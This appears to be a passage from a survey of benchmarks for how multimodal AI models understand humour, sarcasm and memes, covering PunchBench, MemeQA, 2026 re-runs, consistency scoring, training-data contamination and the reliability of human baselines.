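Ouyang and colleagues wanted a test that a model couldn't pass by reading the caption alone. They collected 6,000 image-caption pairs from three older datasets, including Hessel and colleagues' New Yorker cartoons, and from social media and cartoon websites. Half contain a "punchline", which here covers humour and sarcasm. For the new pairs, more than ten people voted on whether the pair made them laugh, and a label needed over 80% of the votes.

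GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote each caption twice. One photograph of dreadful weather has the caption "Perfect flying weather in April." The first rewrite, "This April offers ideal conditions for flying!", keeps the sarcasm. The second, "Bad flying weather this April", reverses the literal meaning and so removes the sarcasm. GPT-4o and the open model CogVLM2 both found the punchline in the original, missed it in the first rewrite and wrongly found one in the second. Comparing each caption with the weather in the photograph would have given the right answer all three times.

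The questions come in four formats: yes or no, a choice between two options, a choice among four, and a written answer. Some ask whether there is a punchline and others ask why. The table shows how GPT-4o did with each kind of caption. For the "why" questions, Ouyang and colleagues used only the original and reworded captions.

| Question | Original | Reworded | Reversed | Average | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
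| Is there a punchline? | 81.1% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 77.5% | 98.3% |
| Which of two captions makes one? | 67.7% | 63.4% | 61.5% | 64.2% | 97.7% |
| Which of four descriptions is right? | 55.3% | 51.0% | 46.2% | 50.8% | 90.7% |
| Is this the right explanation? | 76.9% | 73.3% | – | 75.1% | 96.0% |
| Which of two explanations is right? | 60.2% | 58.2% | – | 59.2% | 93.0% |
| Write the explanation | 49.8% | 44.6% | – | 47.2% | 100% |

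GPT-4o lost two to five points when the wording changed and six to nine when the meaning changed. Weaker models could lose more. CogVLM2's accuracy in choosing between two captions fell from 64.8% on the originals to 52.2% on the reworded ones, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the drops to shortcuts in the original captions, but there are two other possible causes. The models may have seen some of the original pairs in training, and rewording can destroy a joke. For example, "I love his bedtime routine", the caption with the baby and the microphone, stops being a pun if "ritual" replaces "routine", but the labelling rule would still count it as a punchline. The human scores suggest that such items are uncommon.

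The formats are also harder to compare than they look. Ouyang and colleagues rank the yes-or-no questions as easiest and the four-option and written ones as hardest. Part of that order is arithmetic, because a guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time. A rough correction is

share above guessing = (score − chance) ÷ (100% − chance)

After correcting for lucky guesses, GPT-4o scores 55% on the yes-or-no question about punchlines, 34% on the choice among four descriptions and 28% on the choice between two captions. The order is the same for all 12 models in the study, so the choice between two captions was the hardest. In that format, the wrong option is a plain description of the picture. CogVLM2 preferred one such description, "Rainy and cloudy skies this April", to the sarcastic caption, which looks like literal bias. The four-option questions may contain a clue to the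 answer, since in both of the paper's examples only the right option mentions a punchline.

Having models answer easier questions about a pair before the harder one raised nearly every score by one to four points. GPT-4o's score for written explanations rose from 47.2% to 50.1%. However, the published prompt for written explanations first asks which of two explanations is right, so the model had apparently just read the reference answer next to a false one, which makes the small gain surprising.

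GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the written explanations by comparing them with the human ones. People score 100% on that task automatically because their explanations are the reference. To check the judge, three students compared pairs of explanations by different models, and their ranking of six models matched the judge's. This supports the ranking but not the figure of 47.2%, because a judge that was too strict with every model would produce the same order. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

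### MemeQA and the choice of wrong answers

In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options largely determine the score. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this while building *MemeQA*, a test of 9,031 questions about 950 memes from Facebook. One meme uses the template of a woman yelling at a cat and labels the woman "Anti-Maskers" and the cat "God". Annotators wrote out how they got from a meme to its meaning, and the researchers turned those steps into questions about visual details, background knowledge, the people the meme targets, its attitude towards them, intermediate conclusions and the author's intent.

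At first the wrong options came mostly from other memes, and the open model Qwen2-VL scored around 90%. The researchers then had Llama 3.1, a language model, write new wrong options wherever Qwen2-VL had answered correctly, and repeated this until Qwen2-VL's score settled. On the finished test, Qwen2-VL averaged 38.1%. The memes stayed the same, so neither figure measures how well it understands memes in general. The finished test is biased against Qwen2-VL relative to other models, because the wrong options were rewritten based on its answers.

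On MemeQA, GPT-4o averaged 59.6% across the 11 question types, and people averaged 81.9%. The gap was 6 points on questions about background knowledge and 38 on questions about intent. MemeQA's answer options, like M-QUEST's, contain the relevant facts, whereas models had to supply the facts themselves on MemeBench. People also did poorly on MemeQA's knowledge questions, scoring 66.7%, because an answer is correct only if it includes every fact the annotator listed and no others.

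A fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL reached 69.8%, well above GPT-4o, but it still had trouble when the correct answer was "None of the above". In a second version of the test, that option replaced the original correct answer in a quarter of the questions outside the sentiment type. On the affected questions with a single right answer, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 95.9% to 67.6%. Its score hardly changed when "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead. This result supports Nguyen and colleagues' suspicion that models often rank the options and pick the best without judging whether it is true. GPT-4o did slightly better overall on the second version, mostly on questions that allow several answers, where "None of the above" can replace a tempting wrong option.

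The style of the options also matters. Annotators often worded the correct options cautiously, with phrases such as "many believe", while the machine-written wrong options sounded confident. The fine-tuned model tended to reject the cautious options.

### Seven benchmarks run again in 2026

Most of the scores come from models that their makers have since replaced. By the end of May 2026, Liang and colleagues had run newer models on seven existing benchmarks for their humour survey, using each benchmark's original prompts. Ten of the eleven models were open, and the only closed one was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

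| Task | Best model | Its score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| YesBut-v2, message | Qwen3.5-27B | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| YesBut-v2, title | Qwen3.5-27B | 83.3% | 97.5% |
| New Yorker matching | GPT-4o | 82.3% | 94.0% |
| MemeQA | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60.4% | 81.9% |
| HumorDB, funny or not | Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| Hero, villain or victim in a meme | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Detecting dark humour | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.4% | – |

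The seventh benchmark, MangaUB, mostly tests recognition, such as counting the characters in a manga panel. GPT-4o scored 95.8% or more on three of its five tasks.

The scores in the MemeQA row aren't directly comparable, because the survey describes the task as filling in blanks, but the human score of 81.9% is Nguyen and colleagues' average over all 11 question types. On the two fill-in types, people scored about 91% and GPT-4o between 65% and 68%. If the open models answered only those two types, the gap between them and people is closer to 31 points than 21, and GPT-4o is ahead of all of them. GPT-4o's figures for MemeQA and YesBut-v2 match the original papers exactly, so they were probably not new measurements.

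Some low scores look like technical failures. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 12.9% on counting characters, while models a quarter of its size scored above 85%. On New Yorker matching it scored 22.3%, close to chance. These scores are more likely to come from the scoring program failing to parse the model's answers than from poor visual perception.

One comparison bears on whether reasoning helps. Qwen3-VL-8B has a "Thinking" variant that reasons at length before it answers.

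| Task | Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking variant |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting dark humour | 49.4% | 66.4% |
| Hero, villain or victim | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| YesBut-v2, message | 74.7% | 70.7% |
| YesBut-v2, title | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| New Yorker matching | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| MemeQA | 49.8% | 37.7% |
| Choosing the next manga panel | 48.6% | 32.8% |

The variant did better at two labelling tasks and worse at every interpretation task. Its largest gain is hard to interpret because it started from 49.4% on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than chance, and a model can improve on that score just by changing how readily it answers "yes". The losses are consistent enough to take seriously, but they come from one small model. On HumorBench, reasoning models generally did better.

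This comparison includes no closed model newer than GPT-4o, so it can't show how well the best current systems do on these seven tests. Elsewhere, OpenAI's o3 had already reached 83.3% on New Yorker matching, a point above GPT-4o's score here. Wang and colleagues tested models released in 2026 on MemeBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points below two people.

### Right once and right every time

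Liang and colleagues asked each question once and let the open models' answers vary at random, and they warn against reading much into small differences. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much a single try can miss. Their benchmark consists of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It does not test humour, and the questions closest to this subject are 12 text-only ones about implied meaning, including obvious sarcasm.

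The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If a model gets a question right on five of the six tries, its single-try accuracy is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries out of six leave out the wrong one, so the chance that four tries picked at random are all correct is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues score a family by multiplying this chance across its four questions. A model that is always right on three questions and right five times out of six on the fourth has a single-try accuracy of 96%, but a family score of 33%.

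The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single tries right and averaged 85.8% on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the family score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, with misjudged positions and miscounted objects the most common. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the causes, and a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to perception. Extra reasoning did little to reduce such errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42 points to its family score in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only 3 in vision.

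The 73% share of perceptual errors is not a reliable estimate for memes, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and 58% of them include a picture. The share also depends on how much a question leaves the model to infer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models. It attributes 53% to perception and 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't show, such as a past event or a motive. Jokes depend heavily on such inference, so perception could well account for less than 53% of the errors on them, but neither benchmark measures this.

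Humour researchers could measure consistency with data they already have. PunchBench's three captions for a picture form a family much like those of Kelly and colleagues. GPT-4o correctly answered 81.1%, 77.0% and 74.4% of the yes-or-no questions about them. If every picture appears with all three captions, GPT-4o got the whole set right for between 32.5% and 74.4% of pictures, or about 46% if its errors were unrelated. PunchBench's average of 77.5% doesn't show where in that range the true figure lies.

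### Pictures that models have already seen

A model may know a popular meme or cartoon, such as Nast's drawing, from its training, because people post and explain such images in many places. MemeQA uses memes that another contest published in 2021, and PunchBench takes part of its material from public datasets. Familiar images may also have helped GPT-4o on HumorDB.

To deal with the problem, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, published 112 of them and kept the other 432 private. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after data collection ended. The published questions still rank the models almost exactly as the full set does, with a correlation of 0.97.

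Test material is harder to keep secret when it uses memes. A researcher can hide a new question about a famous meme, but the meme and its explanations are already public. New memes avoid this problem but, like this week's editorial cartoons, may refer to things that were not in the model's training data. Researchers can also change the picture or caption, which is probably the easiest option. A model that had memorised why "Perfect flying weather in April" is funny would get the reversed caption wrong.

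### Disagreement and human baselines

Even a perfect reader can lose marks when annotators disagree. Suppose that three people label each meme as sarcastic or not, that each of them is right 80% of the time, and that the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

of cases, so a reader who was never wrong would score 89.6%. A fourth person as good as the first three would score only 73.8%, because that person's errors add to the labels' errors. A model at 80% on this test would be ahead of the typical annotator and still misread some memes. Real annotators tend to stumble on the same memes, which changes the numbers but not the point.

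Dataset makers often remove disputed items, as PunchBench does with its 80% rule for new pairs. MemeQA's makers had a second person answer each question and kept only the 88% on which that person agreed with the answer key. This produces cleaner labels and higher human scores. In Kelly and colleagues' data, four people tried each of 315 candidate questions and got 80.3% right. Keeping only the 136 questions that passed the checks raised the same people's accuracy to 90.8%. One of those checks required at least three of the four to answer correctly.

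The human side of most comparisons also rests on very few people:

| Test | Human score | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| New Yorker matching | 94.0% | Three people close to the project |
| YesBut-v2 | 91.3% and 97.5% | Three people, 50 comics |
| PunchBench, choice questions | 90.7% to 98.3% | Three undergraduates, 100 questions per format |
| MemeQA | 81.9% | Apparently two people, whom the paper thanks |
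| MemeBench | 83.0% | Two people, 150 memes |

With 300 answers, chance can move a score like PunchBench's 90.7% by about three points either way. That hardly affects the comparison with GPT-4o, which is 40 points behind. It matters more for YesBut-v2's messages, where three people's 150 answers give a margin of error of four or five points and the best model is less than seven points behind.

Human scores can depend more on who takes the test than on how many people take it. Most newspaper readers in LeRoy Carl's study missed the point of the cartoons he showed them, while the people tested for these benchmarks are mostly students, researchers or fans of the material. On the New Yorker matching task, GPT-4o scores 12 points below the three people close to the project but 29 points above the 21 non-experts tested by Vural and colleagues.
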